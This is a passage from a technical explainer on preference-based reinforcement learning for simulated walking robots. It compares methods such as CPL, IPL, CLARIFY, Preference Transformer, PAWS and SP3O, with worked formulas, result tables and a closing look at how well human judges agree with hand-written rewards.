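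The researchers tested PREC with 30 simulated people on HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. On Hopper and Walker2d, each person had their own weights for saving energy, staying stable and keeping a regular gait, and labelled 50 clips, so three equal groups would have 500 labels each. On all four robots, PREC with three or five groups satisfied both the average person and the least satisfied 30% better than one policy for everyone or a separate policy for each person did.

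Which method works best depends on how many labels each person has given. On the Hopper, PREC generally did much better than both alternatives with 10 to 50 labels per person. With 500 labels each, separate policies gave the highest average satisfaction. The single shared policy did surprisingly well for the least satisfied people when labels were scarce, but much worse for them as the number grew from 100 to 500. With few labels, it may have learned mainly what everyone agreed on, such as not falling.

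PREC works poorly for people whose taste doesn't match any group. Someone has to choose the number of groups in advance, and a lone person who wants the Walker to creep will get the policy of the group that fits their labels best, even if that fit is poor. Real tastes may also divide less neatly than those of the simulated people, who all cared about the same three things in different proportions.

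## What do contrastive objectives do differently?

*Contrastive* training teaches a network by comparing examples with each other instead of giving each one a target. An ordinary reward model learns this way, because its loss depends only on the difference between two clips' predicted rewards. But researchers mostly use the term for two other ideas. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), which Hejna and colleagues built on the regret model, compares clips to train the policy directly, without a reward model. CLARIFY, a 2025 method, compares clips to learn which ones a judge can tell apart, uses this to choose better questions, and then learns a reward in the usual way.

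### From regret to a policy

The regret model is hard to use directly because it needs the advantage of every action under an optimal policy, which nobody has yet. CPL avoids this by changing the goal slightly. As in SAC, the policy earns a bonus for acting randomly, and a setting called α controls the size of the bonus. Brian Ziebart showed in 2010 that an optimal policy for this goal gives each action a probability that depends only on its advantage:

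π\*(a|s) = exp(A\*(s, a) / α)

Taking the logarithm of both sides gives

A\*(s, a) = α × log π\*(a|s)

If α is 0.1, an action that the optimal policy takes half the time has an advantage of −0.07, and one that it takes 1% of the time has an advantage of −0.46. (The Walker's torques vary continuously, so π is strictly a probability density, but the argument is the same.) A clip's regret is therefore −α times the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions. Putting this into the regret model gives

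P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(L₁ − L₂))), where L = Σ log π\*(a|s)

The formula no longer contains a reward or an advantage, only π\*, the policy to be learned. CPL replaces π\* with a policy network and adjusts the network's weights to make the judge's answers as probable as possible.

Suppose the log-probabilities of the actions add up to −40 in the preferred clip and −46 in the other. With α at 0.1, the difference of 6 becomes 0.6, so P is 0.65 and the loss, −log P, is 0.44. Training makes the torques in the preferred clip more probable and those in the other clip less probable. If the totals reach −30 and −60, P rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05.

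Contrastive preference learning (CPL) uses ordinary supervised learning, with no Q-network and no simulation. When Hejna and colleagues trained robot arms from camera images, CPL took 10.2 hours and used 2.1 million weights, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million weights for learning a reward and then a policy with IQL.

CPL also removes the problem of the unknown constant in a learned reward. A policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so CPL can't make every action more probable at once. Hejna and colleagues prove that any policy CPL learns is optimal for some reward, but if the judge has given few answers, that reward may not be the judge's.

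DPPO, which Gaon An and colleagues also published in 2023, trains a policy on comparisons without a reward model, like CPL. It scores each clip by how closely the policy's actions match the clip's, and trains the policy to give the preferred clip the higher score. CPL's score can be much the same. In the robot-arm tests, the policy had a fixed amount of randomness, so Hejna and colleagues used the negative squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one as the log-probability. CPL's advantage is mainly theoretical, since its derivation shows which policy the training should converge to and under what assumptions.

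### Keeping to the recorded actions

Many policies fit a limited set of comparisons equally well, and some favour actions that appear in none of the comparisons. Hejna and colleagues illustrate this with a single state and three actions. The judge has compared only the first two and preferred each equally often. A policy that takes each of these half the time fits the answers perfectly, and so does one that takes each 10% of the time and the third action 80%. For a Walker, the third action could be a set of torques that makes it fall on its back.

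CPL therefore includes a conservative term, adapted from DPPO, which multiplies the rejected clip's total by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.5, the loss becomes

loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−α(L₁ − 0.5 × L₂))))

where L₁ belongs to the preferred clip. The totals of −40 and −46 now give a loss of 1.87. If the policy makes the actions in both clips more probable, so that the totals rise to −30 and −36, the loss falls to 1.46. Without λ it would be 0.44 in both cases. Training still pushes down the probability of the rejected clip's actions, but only half as hard as it pushes up the preferred clip's. On balance this keeps the policy close to recorded movement, including some that the judge disliked.

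### What CPL needs from the judge

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the optimal policy if it has unlimited comparisons from a judge whose answers follow the regret model with some randomness. The learner also has to know how strongly the judge discounts the future, which a person would find hard to explain. Assmus and colleagues' objection to the regret model also applies here, since a judge may not know what an optimal policy would do.

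The most serious problem arises when a judge considers only what happens in the clip. In the earlier example of the sprint and the recovery, such a judge picks the sprint, in which the Walker runs fast but is about to fall. CPL then makes all the sprint's actions more probable, including those that pitch the Walker forward. A method that learns a reward from the same answer may still avoid the fall, because its reinforcement learning step accounts for the reward the Walker loses by falling. CPL has no such step, so it relies on the judge to consider what happens after the clip.

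The robot-arm tests couldn't reveal this weakness because the program that answered the comparisons behaved almost exactly as CPL assumes. It based its answers on regret estimated from an expert policy that always succeeded.

### Getting the reward back from the Q-network

A different way to drop the reward model is to keep the part of reinforcement learning that looks ahead. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, start from the equation that methods like PEBBLE use to train a Q-network, in which Q is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Their method, IPL, turns the equation round:

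reward = Q(s, a) − γ × V(next state)

If an action has a Q-value of 20.5, the next state has a value of 20 and γ is 0.99, the implied reward is 20.5 − 0.99 × 20 = 0.7. IPL adds up these implied rewards over each clip, puts the totals into the Bradley-Terry formula, and adjusts the Q-network until it predicts the judge's answers. It alternates these adjustments with updates to V, which can also use recorded movement that nobody has compared. The policy then learns to favour actions with high Q-values. Like most reward models, IPL assumes that judges compare clips by total reward rather than regret.

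The unknown constant causes more trouble here than in an ordinary reward model. Adding 1 to every implied reward leaves the predicted answers unchanged but raises the Q-values by up to 1 / (1 − 0.99), or 100. As the policy improves, the Q-values can keep growing. IPL prevents this by penalizing the squares of the implied rewards, which keeps them near zero. Without the penalty, its D4RL score fell from 74 to 10 on the Hopper's medium-replay recordings and from 60 to 5 on the Walker's.

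### Tests on recorded walking

The CPL and IPL papers both tested their methods on the same human comparisons of recorded Hopper and Walker movement, with 500 comparisons for each medium-replay dataset and 100 for each medium-expert dataset. Both also reported results for an ordinary reward model followed by IQL. The IPL scores come from the end of training and the CPL scores from the best point during training, so they can't be compared directly. Each method should be compared with the reward model in its own paper.

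| Recorded movement | IPL study: reward model | IPL study: IPL | CPL study: reward model | CPL study: CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 70 | 74 | 60 | 72 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 69 | 60 | 72 | 48 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 103 | 75 | 89 | 109 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 109 | 109 | 100 | 109 |

Neither method is clearly better than learning a reward. CPL's largest gain is on the Hopper's medium-expert data. That data is a poor test of what a method has learned from comparisons, because in the IPL study, training on the true reward scored only 74 there, while training on a learned reward scored 103. On the more informative medium-replay data, CPL did better than the reward model on the Hopper, where the reward model's runs varied widely, and much worse on the Walker.

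Hejna and colleagues suggest that the Walker answers may not follow the regret model, because they came from a single person applying rules chosen in advance. If those rules were about what is visible in the clip, one would expect this result from a method that relies on the judge to look ahead.

The 100 or 500 answers in these tests were too few for CPL, so the team first trained another network to predict the person's choice between two whole clips, then used its predictions to label many more pairs. This extra network makes the method less simple than the derivation suggests, though it isn't a reward model in the usual sense because it doesn't score individual steps. The team ran these tests in DPPO's code and kept DPPO's version of this network, changing mainly the loss.

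Tuning seems to matter at least as much as the choice of method. An earlier study reported a score of 12 for an ordinary reward model on the Hopper's medium-replay data. Hejna and Sadigh reached 70 with the same kind of model, which they attribute to careful tuning and to training on shorter pieces of each clip, as SURF does. This 58-point gain is much larger than any difference between methods in the table. IPL's clearest benefit is consistency, since its scores varied less between runs than the reward model's on three of these four datasets.

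### Adding rewards and safety labels

Sometimes the learner has a reward as well as comparisons. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, use both in a method called Dual-Feedback Actor (DFA). In its basic form, the judge compares two actions in the same state, and the policy's probabilities predict the answer:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(log π(a₁|s) − log π(a₂|s))))

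This is CPL's formula for clips that are one step long and start in the same state. DFA also accepts comparisons of whole runs, for which it adds up the log-probabilities as CPL does.

When a numerical reward is available, DFA turns it into comparisons. It trains a Q-network on the reward, as SAC does, and picks a stored state. It then compares the action the robot chose there with the action it chose in the most similar stored state, and treats the one with the higher Q-value as preferred. Any human answers go into the same loss. Khorasani and colleagues prove that if the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to optimal Q-values, and the pairs cover all actions evenly, minimising this loss gives the same policy that SAC is designed to find.

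DFA did as well as SAC or better on Walker2d, Hopper, Swimmer and Humanoid, over five runs of ten million time steps each, and its returns fluctuated less during training. Khorasani and colleagues conclude that numerical rewards can be dropped without losing performance if the preferences agree with the optimal Q-values. But every comparison in these tests came from a Q-network trained on the true reward, so the robots never learned to walk without a numerical reward. The results show that comparing actions is a good way to update a policy when the Q-values are already available. SAC's fluctuations may have come partly from its small replay buffer, which held only 20,000 time steps, or 20 full episodes, though DFA's buffer was the same size.

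The team tested DFA without rewards, but only in a small grid world, where it learned faster than a reward model combined with PPO. In the main version of that test, 500 simulated judges voted on each comparison, which removes most random errors. The basic form of DFA would be hard to use with human judges for a Walker, because they would have to choose between two sets of six torques.

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) combines CPL with a second kind of feedback, a label that marks each clip as safe or unsafe. Its method, PreSA, trains the policy with a version of CPL's loss and requires the policy to make safe clips more probable than average and unsafe clips less probable. If the policy breaks this requirement, the weight on safety rises automatically.

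A program supplied 10,000 comparisons and the safety labels for versions of Walker2d and Swimmer in which the robot must not move too fast. On Walker2d, PreSA scored 0.79 for reward with no safety cost, while a method that learned separate models of reward and cost scored 0.11 and broke the safety limit. Imitating the safe clips scored 0.78 with almost no cost, so the comparisons added very little and the result is not strong evidence for CPL's approach. On Swimmer, PreSA's cost was about twice the limit.

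### Asking about clips that look different

CPL and its relatives change how a learner uses people's answers, whereas *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changes which clips people compare. It addresses the problem that people often can't choose between two similar clips. PB² reduces this problem by training policies that move differently, but an offline learner can't produce new movement, so CLARIFY looks for clearer pairs among the existing recordings.

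The method uses a network to turn each clip into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that gives the clip's position on a map. One loss trains the network to keep enough information in the embedding for a second network to reproduce the clip's actions. Two other losses use the judge's answers to arrange the embeddings on the map.

**The ambiguity loss** moves two clips apart if the judge could choose between them, and together if the judge skipped the pair:

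loss = (average distance in skipped pairs) − (average distance in answered pairs)

This loss does not depend on which clip won. With few answers, the network can also overfit, or map all the clips from skipped pairs to the same point.

**The quadrilateral loss** takes two answered comparisons at a time. If w and l are the winner and loser of one comparison, w′ and l′ are those of the other, and d is the distance between two clips, it is

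loss = d(w, w′) + d(l, l′) − d(w, l′) − d(w′, l)

Training brings the two winners together and the two losers together, and moves each winner away from the other comparison's loser. Every pair of comparisons provides an example, so 200 answers give 19,900 examples. A single example can be misleading. If a sprint beats a walk and a stumble beats a fall, the loss pulls the sprint towards the stumble, even though the walk is better than the stumble. But over many comparisons, better clips win more often, so these errors should partly cancel out. When Mu and colleagues tried the loss on 1,000 random numbers between 0 and 1, the resulting map ordered them smoothly from high to low.

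CLARIFY chooses questions by checking how often the judge could answer at each distance on the map. If the judge answered 80% of the pairs at one distance and 30% at another, CLARIFY keeps many more candidates at the first distance. It then picks the remaining pairs on which its three reward models disagree most. On two robot-arm tasks, always choosing the distances that looked clearest worked worse, probably because the chosen pairs were too alike.

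### Does CLARIFY help robots walk?

Mu and colleagues tested CLARIFY on recordings made in the same way as those of Choi and colleagues, with 500 questions for the Cheetah and 200 for the Walker. A program answered by comparing total rewards, but skipped a pair if the difference was less than

ε × (clip length) × (average reward per step in the recordings)

If the average reward is 0.5 and ε is 0.5, the total rewards of two 50-step clips must differ by at least 12.5 for the judge to choose between them. It wouldn't choose between clips with totals of 30 and 20, for example. All the methods in the table trained their policies with IQL, and each return is an average of six runs.

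| Method | Cheetah, ε = 0.5 | Walker, ε = 0.5 | Cheetah, ε = 0.7 | Walker, ε = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 205 | 323 | 235 | 306 |
| Choosing pairs by disagreement | 532 | 646 | 514 | 664 |
| LiRE | 554 | 789 | 515 | 795 |
| CLARIFY | 617 | 796 | 593 | 817 |
| True reward | 607 | 830 | 607 | 830 |

CLARIFY came close to the true reward on both robots. Its lead over LiRE, the method that sorts clips into ranked lists, is clear on the Cheetah but small on the Walker. The test may have put LiRE at a disadvantage, because LiRE normally learns from near-equal pairs as ties and here had to discard them. CLARIFY could still use those pairs to arrange its map.

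With ε at 0.5, the program could answer 47% of CLARIFY's questions about the Walker, 36% of the ordinary reward model's and only 16% of those chosen by disagreement. Reward models tend to disagree about pairs with nearly equal scores, which a judge often can't tell apart. This may be another reason choosing questions by disagreement has helped so unreliably.

Still, clear questions are not enough. If skipped questions counted towards the budget of 200, choosing pairs by disagreement produced only about 31 usable answers, compared with about 73 for the ordinary reward model, which seems to have used random pairs. Yet the robot trained on the 31 answers walked twice as well. CLARIFY probably works because it first removes unclear pairs and then chooses by disagreement among the rest.

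People also found CLARIFY's questions easier. In a test on the Walker with 100 human answers per run and three runs per method, the judges could choose between the clips in 63% of CLARIFY's pairs, compared with 53% of pairs chosen by disagreement. Their choices matched the true reward 87% of the time with CLARIFY and 67% with disagreement, and the returns were 421 and 266, respectively. This is early evidence that clearer questions help people teach a robot to walk, because the judges were the researchers themselves and both returns are far below those in the simulated test.

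## Which steps of a clip earn the credit, and how long should a clip be?

A judge who prefers one clip of a Walker to another doesn't say which moment decided the choice. Choosing clearer pairs, as CLARIFY does, doesn't solve this problem, because the learner still has to divide the credit for each choice among the 50 or 100 time steps of a clip. Longer clips show the judge more movement but make the credit harder to assign.

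### Three rewards with the same score

Suppose a clip has three steps, in which the Walker pushes off, swings a leg forward and lands on it. Three reward models could score the clip like this:

| Reward model | Push-off | Swing | Landing | Clip's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

If the models also give the other clip the same total, they predict the same answer from the judge but train different policies. Under A, the policy gets more reward by pushing off as often as possible, however badly it lands. Under B, it gets no reward until it completes a stride. Under C, it gets as much reward for balancing on one leg as for finishing the stride.

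More comparisons can rule out some of these rewards. If the judge also prefers this clip to one in which the Walker pushes off, swings and falls, A must be wrong, because it gives both clips a score of 1. B and C both fit this preference as long as they give the fall no reward. To choose between them, the learner would need clips that show a landing without the usual push-off and swing before it, and such clips are rare in walking.

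Taranovic and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between how the reward model is trained and how it is used. The model learns from whole-clip totals, but the policy then trains on the model's rewards for single steps, which the comparisons don't test directly.

In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined the rewards that an ordinary reward model gave to each step of a robot arm pulling out a peg. More than 40% of the recorded steps had a true reward below 0.05, but the model gave most steps about 0.4 to 0.5. A simpler explanation than the researchers' own is that each human answer pushes the rewards of all the steps in a clip equally. They argue that training stops pushing two clips' scores apart once the preferred clip is ahead, but training keeps widening that gap, which is the problem that STAR's margin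 addresses.

Flat rewards probably do less harm when training walking robots than when training robot arms. An arm may earn most of its true reward in the few moments when it succeeds, while a robot that walks well earns a similar reward throughout its stride.

### Weighting steps by attention

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, changed the ordinary reward model in two ways. They let a step's reward depend on everything that happened earlier in the clip, and they let some steps count for more than others:

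clip's score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Here r is a step's reward and w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The network is a transformer, the type used in language models, whose *attention* layers combine information from different steps. The last layer gives every step two lists of numbers, a query and a key. It compares each query with the keys of all the steps and turns the results into shares that add up to 1. A step's weight is the average share it receives across all the queries. The weight therefore depends on the whole clip, while the reward depends only on that step and the ones before it.

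Suppose a Walker takes two good steps and then stumbles, with rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and −1 and weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The clip's score is −0.58, whereas equal weights would give −0.10. The weights also determine how strongly training adjusts each step's reward, so if the judge rejects this clip, training pushes down the stumble's reward seven times as hard as the first step's.

Kim and colleagues train the policy on the step rewards alone, without the weights, so every step counts equally again. Attention can help the policy only by improving the step rewards.

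The researchers compared 100-step clips of recorded movement themselves, making 500 comparisons for each medium-replay dataset and 100 for each medium-expert dataset. They also had a program judge clips by adding up the true reward. They trained all policies with IQL, and each score is on the D4RL scale, averaged over eight runs.

| Recorded movement | True reward | Ordinary model, human answers | Preference Transformer, human answers | Ordinary model, program's answers | Preference Transformer, program's answers |
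|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 83 | 12 | 85 | 63 | 94 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 74 | 58 | 69 | 80 | 39 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 73 | 72 | 71 | 66 | 77 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 108 | 108 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

With human answers, the Preference Transformer did better than the ordinary model on the Hopper and about the same on the Walker. The largest gain, from 12 to 85, is weak evidence that attention helps, because Hejna and Sadigh's carefully tuned ordinary model reached 70. With the program's answers, both models averaged 80 over the four datasets. A third model, which had a memory of earlier steps but weighted all steps equally, averaged 86 with those answers and 71 with human ones.

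Memory may therefore matter at least as much as the weights. Kim and colleagues taught the Hopper to do double backflips with 300 human answers, given in three rounds of 100. A Hopper trained with an ordinary reward model failed to learn them. A reward for a double flip must depend on how many times the robot has already turned over, and the current state alone may not show that.

The evidence that the weights pick out important moments comes from an Ant walking through a maze. The weights rose sharply when the Ant turned towards the goal and when it flipped onto its back. With human answers, the Preference Transformer averaged 49 on four such maze datasets, while the ordinary model averaged 20. A few decisive moments may therefore matter more for finding a route than for keeping a steady gait.

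A reward with memory also creates a problem for the policy, which receives only the current state. That state may not show why the same movement earns different rewards at different times. Kim and colleagues tried giving the policy the reward predicted for the previous step as an extra input, but the average score on the Hopper and Walker data fell from 84 to 77. They suspect that IQL's settings, which suit policies without memory, caused the drop.

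### Weighting steps by an expert's example

Attention has to find the decisive steps using the same answers that left them ambiguous. Gao and colleagues add outside information, in the form of one recording of an expert doing the task. Their method, SPW, finds the expert's most similar state and action for each step of a clip and measures the distance d to it. The step's weight is

w = exp(−d / τ) / (sum of exp(−d / τ) over the clip)

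The setting τ controls how uneven the weights are, and 0.7 worked best. With τ = 0.7, three steps at distances of 0.1, 0.8 and 1.5 from the expert get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An ordinary reward model then learns from the weighted sums.

The main tests used robot arms. With one demonstration and 200 answers, SPW had the highest success rate on six of eight tasks, although the five other preference methods compared had no demonstration to learn from.

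For a walking robot, the weights could be largest on the wrong steps. If a Walker strides well and then falls, the fall is the part least like the expert, so it gets the smallest weight. When the judge rejects the clip because of the fall, training mostly lowers the rewards of the good strides. Other clips that win for their good strides would raise those rewards again, but the fall would still get little of the blame.

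### Crediting the whole clip

PAWS, which Taranovic and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, learns from recorded clips in three stages. It doesn't divide the credit among a clip's steps when it trains the policy.

1. **Scoring.** A network estimates the advantage of each state and action and adds these estimates up over a clip. Training fits the totals to the judge's answers with the Bradley-Terry formula, much as in the regret model.
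2. **Weighting.** Each clip gets the weight exp(A / λ), where A is the clip's total advantage.
3. **Copying.** The policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, and every action counts in proportion to the weight of its clip.

If A, B and C in the first example were estimates of advantage, they would all give that clip the same weight. The policy would copy the push-off, the swing and the landing with that same weight, so it wouldn't matter which estimate was right.

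The setting λ controls how selective the copying is. Suppose four clips have weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1. Their *effective sample size* is

(4 + 2 + 1 + 1)² / (4² + 2² + 1² + 1²) = 64 / 22 = 2.9

The four clips have an effective size of about 2.9, meaning they count as about 2.9 equally weighted clips. Halving λ squares the weights, to 16, 4, 1 and 1, and reduces the effective size to 1.8. Doubling λ raises it to 3.7. If λ is too small, the policy copies only a few clips, whose scores may be wrong. If it is too large, the policy copies the bad clips almost as much as the good ones. PAWS searches for the λ that gives a chosen effective size, which was 30% of the available samples in the walking tests.

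### What PAWS achieved on walking robots

For each robot, Taranovic and colleagues recorded equal amounts of movement from four versions of a policy, ranging from poor to good. Episodes lasted 250 steps and never ended early. Each method had 50 or 500 comparisons and no large store of unjudged movement. The table shows average returns over ten runs, taken from the best point in training, first with 50 comparisons and then with 500. PAWS has two versions, one that scores clips with a transformer and one that uses a simpler network to process each step separately.

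| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, ignoring the answers | 546 / 593 | 1,019 / 1,085 | 456 / 401 | 167 / 266 |
| Learned advantage with IQL | 567 / 847 | 1,029 / 1,031 | 397 / 571 | 116 / 947 |
| CPL | 508 / 563 | 998 / 950 | 391 / 398 | 119 / 446 |
| CPL+KL, a variant | 518 / 581 | 998 / 948 | 451 / 405 | 123 / 476 |
| Preference Transformer | 505 / 784 | 945 / 968 | 500 / 552 | 150 / 726 |
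| IPL | 384 / 634 | 690 / 1,118 | 436 / 385 | 160 / 251 |
| PAWS, transformer | 685 / 850 | 1,063 / 1,483 | 484 / 563 | 208 / 997 |
| PAWS, simpler network | 707 / 882 | 810 / 1,450 | 512 / 637 | 235 / 1,023 |

(DPPO, which relies on a large store of unjudged movement, did much worse than all of these, with returns between −554 and 74.)

The researchers state that both versions of PAWS beat every other method on all four robots with either number of comparisons, but their results contain three exceptions. With 50 comparisons, the simpler version scored 810 on HalfCheetah, below five of the six other methods in the table and well below plain imitation's 1,019. On the Hopper, the transformer version scored slightly below the Preference Transformer with 50 comparisons, and slightly below the learned advantage with IQL when given 500.

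The better version of PAWS had the highest average in all eight tests. Its lead was larger than the reported margins of error in both Ant tests and in the HalfCheetah and Walker2d tests with 500 comparisons. Chance could explain its lead on the Hopper.

With 500 comparisons, PAWS reached 94% of the best recorded policy's return on the Ant and Walker2d, 81% on the Hopper and 59% on HalfCheetah. With 50 comparisons, it beat the average return of the four recorded policies only on the Ant. On Walker2d that average was 485, and no method scored above 235. Fifty comparisons of recorded clips were evidently too few to teach walking this way with any of the methods for dividing credit.

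Simulated answers may have favoured some methods. The program calculated how probable each clip's actions were under the best of the four recorded policies, and preferred the clip with the more probable actions. As in CPL's derivation, these log-probabilities correspond to advantages, so the simulated preferences were close to what PAWS assumes. CPL makes nearly the same assumption and still did poorly, so the way the answers were simulated can't be the whole reason for PAWS's lead. But a person might like a good gait that differs from the best policy's, and this program would give it a lower score. The team collected human answers only for two robot-arm tasks.

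The recordings may also have helped PAWS, which gives all of a clip's actions the same weight. Each clip came from a single policy, so its quality was fairly even from start to finish. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that PAWS works less well when a clip mixes good and bad actions. A Walker that strides well and then trips produces such a clip. They expect that weighting steps individually would work better if the recordings contained random errors in individual actions.

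The most direct test of crediting whole clips used robot arms. With 500 answers and the simpler network, policies that copied whole clips succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 67% for policies that weighted each step by its own estimated advantage. This supports crediting whole clips, but the team didn't publish the same test on a walking robot.

### Training on new clips without a reward model

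PAWS learns from a fixed set of clips, whereas SP3O, Assmus and colleagues' method, credits whole clips and trains as the robot keeps producing new movement. It assumes that the judge adds a clip's reward to a guess of what the policy shown would earn after the clip ends. One round of training goes like this.

1. The current policy runs for ten episodes, and the program cuts them into clips of equal length.
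2. The program draws random pairs of clips and puts each pair to 50 simulated judges.
3. It turns the share p of judges who prefer the first clip into an estimated difference in score, D = log(p / (1 − p)). If 35 of the 50 prefer it, p is 0.7 and D is 0.85.
4. It makes the actions in the preferred clip more probable and those in the other clip less probable, in proportion to D. As in PPO, limits on each change keep the new policy close to the old one.

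The 50 answers per pair replace the reward model. A single answer shows only which clip won, while a vote of 35 to 15 also shows roughly by how much.

Assmus and colleagues prove that training on clips can push the policy in the same direction as training on whole episodes. The proof assumes that the clips come from the current policy and that the judge correctly predicts what happens after each clip. Without this prediction, training on short clips would not teach the policy to avoid a fall that happens just after a clip ends.

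The SP3O experiments used clips of 5, 20 and 50 steps on the Ant, HalfCheetah and Swimmer. They left out robots whose episodes often end early, which is presumably why Walker and Hopper are missing. The three rival methods, Online DPO, P3O and ZPG, also work without a reward model but compare whole episodes. Each result is an average over 100 runs, measured in reward per time step so that episodes of different lengths can be compared.

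| Robot | SP3O as episodes get longer | Whole-episode methods as episodes get longer |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | improves | Online DPO improves, P3O stays level, ZPG gets worse |
| HalfCheetah | stays level | P3O stays level, Online DPO and ZPG get worse |
| Swimmer | improves | all three get worse |

With the longest episodes, SP3O beat every other method tested on each robot with at least one of its three clip lengths. Trying three lengths gave SP3O three chances to score highest, but the pattern across episode lengths still suggests that clips are easier to learn from than long episodes. The comparison doesn't include PEBBLE or any other method with a reward model, so it doesn't show whether leaving out the reward model is an advantage.

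The number of answers makes SP3O impractical with human judges. The team matched the amount of movement in 45 pairs of whole episodes per update. With episodes of 1,000 steps and clips of 20, that comes to

45 × 1,000 / 20 = 2,250 pairs per update

At 50 answers per pair and 100 updates, one training run uses about 11.25 million answers. At the pace of the 2017 contractors, people would need roughly 9,400 to 15,600 hours to give that many answers. STAR trained a Cheetah with 100 answers, although on a different version of the robot. Assmus and colleagues accept that SP3O suits only cases where feedback is easy to get, and suggest using rules, an AI judge or a model that predicts the answers.

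### Short clips or long ones?

Assmus and colleagues also worked out how clip length affects the error in estimating how good a policy is. If L is the clip length and N is the total number of time steps that the judge sees per update, then with probability 1 − δ the error is at most

(1 / (1 − γ)) × √(L × log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

The first part comes from chance. Longer clips mean fewer clips for the same amount of viewing, so the average over them is less reliable. The second part comes from the judge, whose guess about the future may be wrong by up to ν. That guess makes up most of a short clip's score, but the discount γ shrinks it as clips get longer.

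The example below uses γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05, the 90,000 time steps in 45 pairs of whole episodes, and a made-up ν of 20. The bound assumes that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so the highest possible return is 100.

| Clip length | Chance | Judge's guess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 19.2 | 20.6 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 12.2 | 16.7 |
| 200 | 9.1 | 2.7 | 11.8 |
| 1,000 | 20.2 | 0.0 | 20.2 |

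These are upper limits, not typical errors, and the best length depends heavily on ν and N. With more viewing, chance matters less, so longer clips become practical. If a judge could predict the future perfectly, the shortest clips would be best.

The team checked this on HalfCheetah with clips of 5 to 40 steps and six amounts of viewing, averaging 4,000 runs for each combination. The best length rose steadily with the amount of viewing, as the formula predicts. But the simulated judge used the reward the robot actually collected after each clip instead of guessing it. That reward varies from run to run but isn't biased the way a person's guess might be.

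A different line of theory gives another reason to keep clips short. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, studied a judge who gives each segment of an episode a thumbs up or down. The chance of a thumbs up is the logistic function of the segment's total reward. They proved that the reward lost during learning can grow with the factor

exp(segment length × largest reward per step / 2)

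If that largest reward is 0.1, the factor is 2.7 for 20 steps, 12 for 50 and 148 for 100. The factor grows because a long segment can push the total to where the logistic curve is flat. Raising a total from 1 to 2 increases the chance of a thumbs up from 73% to 88%, but raising it from 10 to 11 increases the chance only from 99.995% to 99.998%, which is too small a change for a learner to detect. When the judge instead reports the total itself, with some random error, the segment length hardly matters.

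Comparisons should suffer less from this, because the answer depends only on the difference between two clips. Two long clips of good walking may both have high totals that are close enough for the answer to be informative. Comparing a long clip of a stride with one of a fall is less informative, because every judge will prefer the stride and the learner can't tell by how much.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extended the result to robots and other systems with too many states to list. They also let the learner choose where to cut each episode, and found that equal lengths give the best guarantee under the standard analysis. So this theory offers no reason to cut a Walker's movement at each footfall. But it assumes that the judge adds up rewards equally well wherever a clip begins and ends, while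 a person may find a complete stride easier to judge than two halves.

Tests of clip length can seem to disagree because they hold different things constant. If the number of comparisons is fixed, the judge sees more movement per answer when clips are longer. In *LEMUR*, each simulated judge answered 300 comparisons of clips lasting 1, 35 or 50 steps. The longer clips worked somewhat better, but the method also learned from single steps. The 2017 robots did much worse with single steps. In Knox and colleagues' simulated tests of clips of 1 to 20 steps, the benefit of longer clips ranged from large to none.

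When the total amount of movement is held roughly constant, the effect of clip length depends on how the learner assigns credit. Taranovic and colleagues tested this on robot arms, using 10,000 comparisons of 64-step clips, 20,000 of 32-step clips and so on. Policies that relied on single-step advantages got sharply worse as clips grew from 1 step to about 16, while PAWS held up much better. The team also trained the advantage network on 64-step clips and then let the policy copy shorter pieces of them, each weighted by its own total. The success rate fell from 78% with full clips to 64% with eight-step pieces, which suggests that the network's totals become less reliable as the pieces get further from the length it was trained on.

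The number of answers is usually the better measure of human judges' time, because they take almost as long to judge very short clips as slightly longer ones.

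## How well do people and AI models serve as judges?

Most answers in the tests so far came from programs that added up the true reward. The human judges were often the researchers themselves, as with the Cheetah in 2017, the behaviours taught with PEBBLE, and LEMUR's two human judges. A person watches a video, while a language model usually reads a list of numbers, so each can miss things that the other picks up. The judgments of either may also depend on things that the hand-written reward leaves out.

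### A judge who disagreed with the formula

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) measured how often a person's choices match a hand-written reward. They taught a simulated drone to fly powerloops, which are repeated vertical circles. The hand-written reward increases with speed around the circle and decreases with jerky commands and drift out of the circle's plane. The person who designed this reward also judged the clips, giving 1,000 usable answers. Training and judging together took 4 hours and 43 minutes.

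| | Person chose the first clip | Person chose the second clip | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward favours the first clip | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Reward favours the second clip | 196 | 238 | 39 |

Excluding ties, the person and the formula agreed on 561 of 924 pairs (60.7%), compared with about 50% expected by chance. Merk and colleagues conclude that the formula misses qualities such as smoothness and timing. This is plausible, since the formula's own designer disagreed with it.

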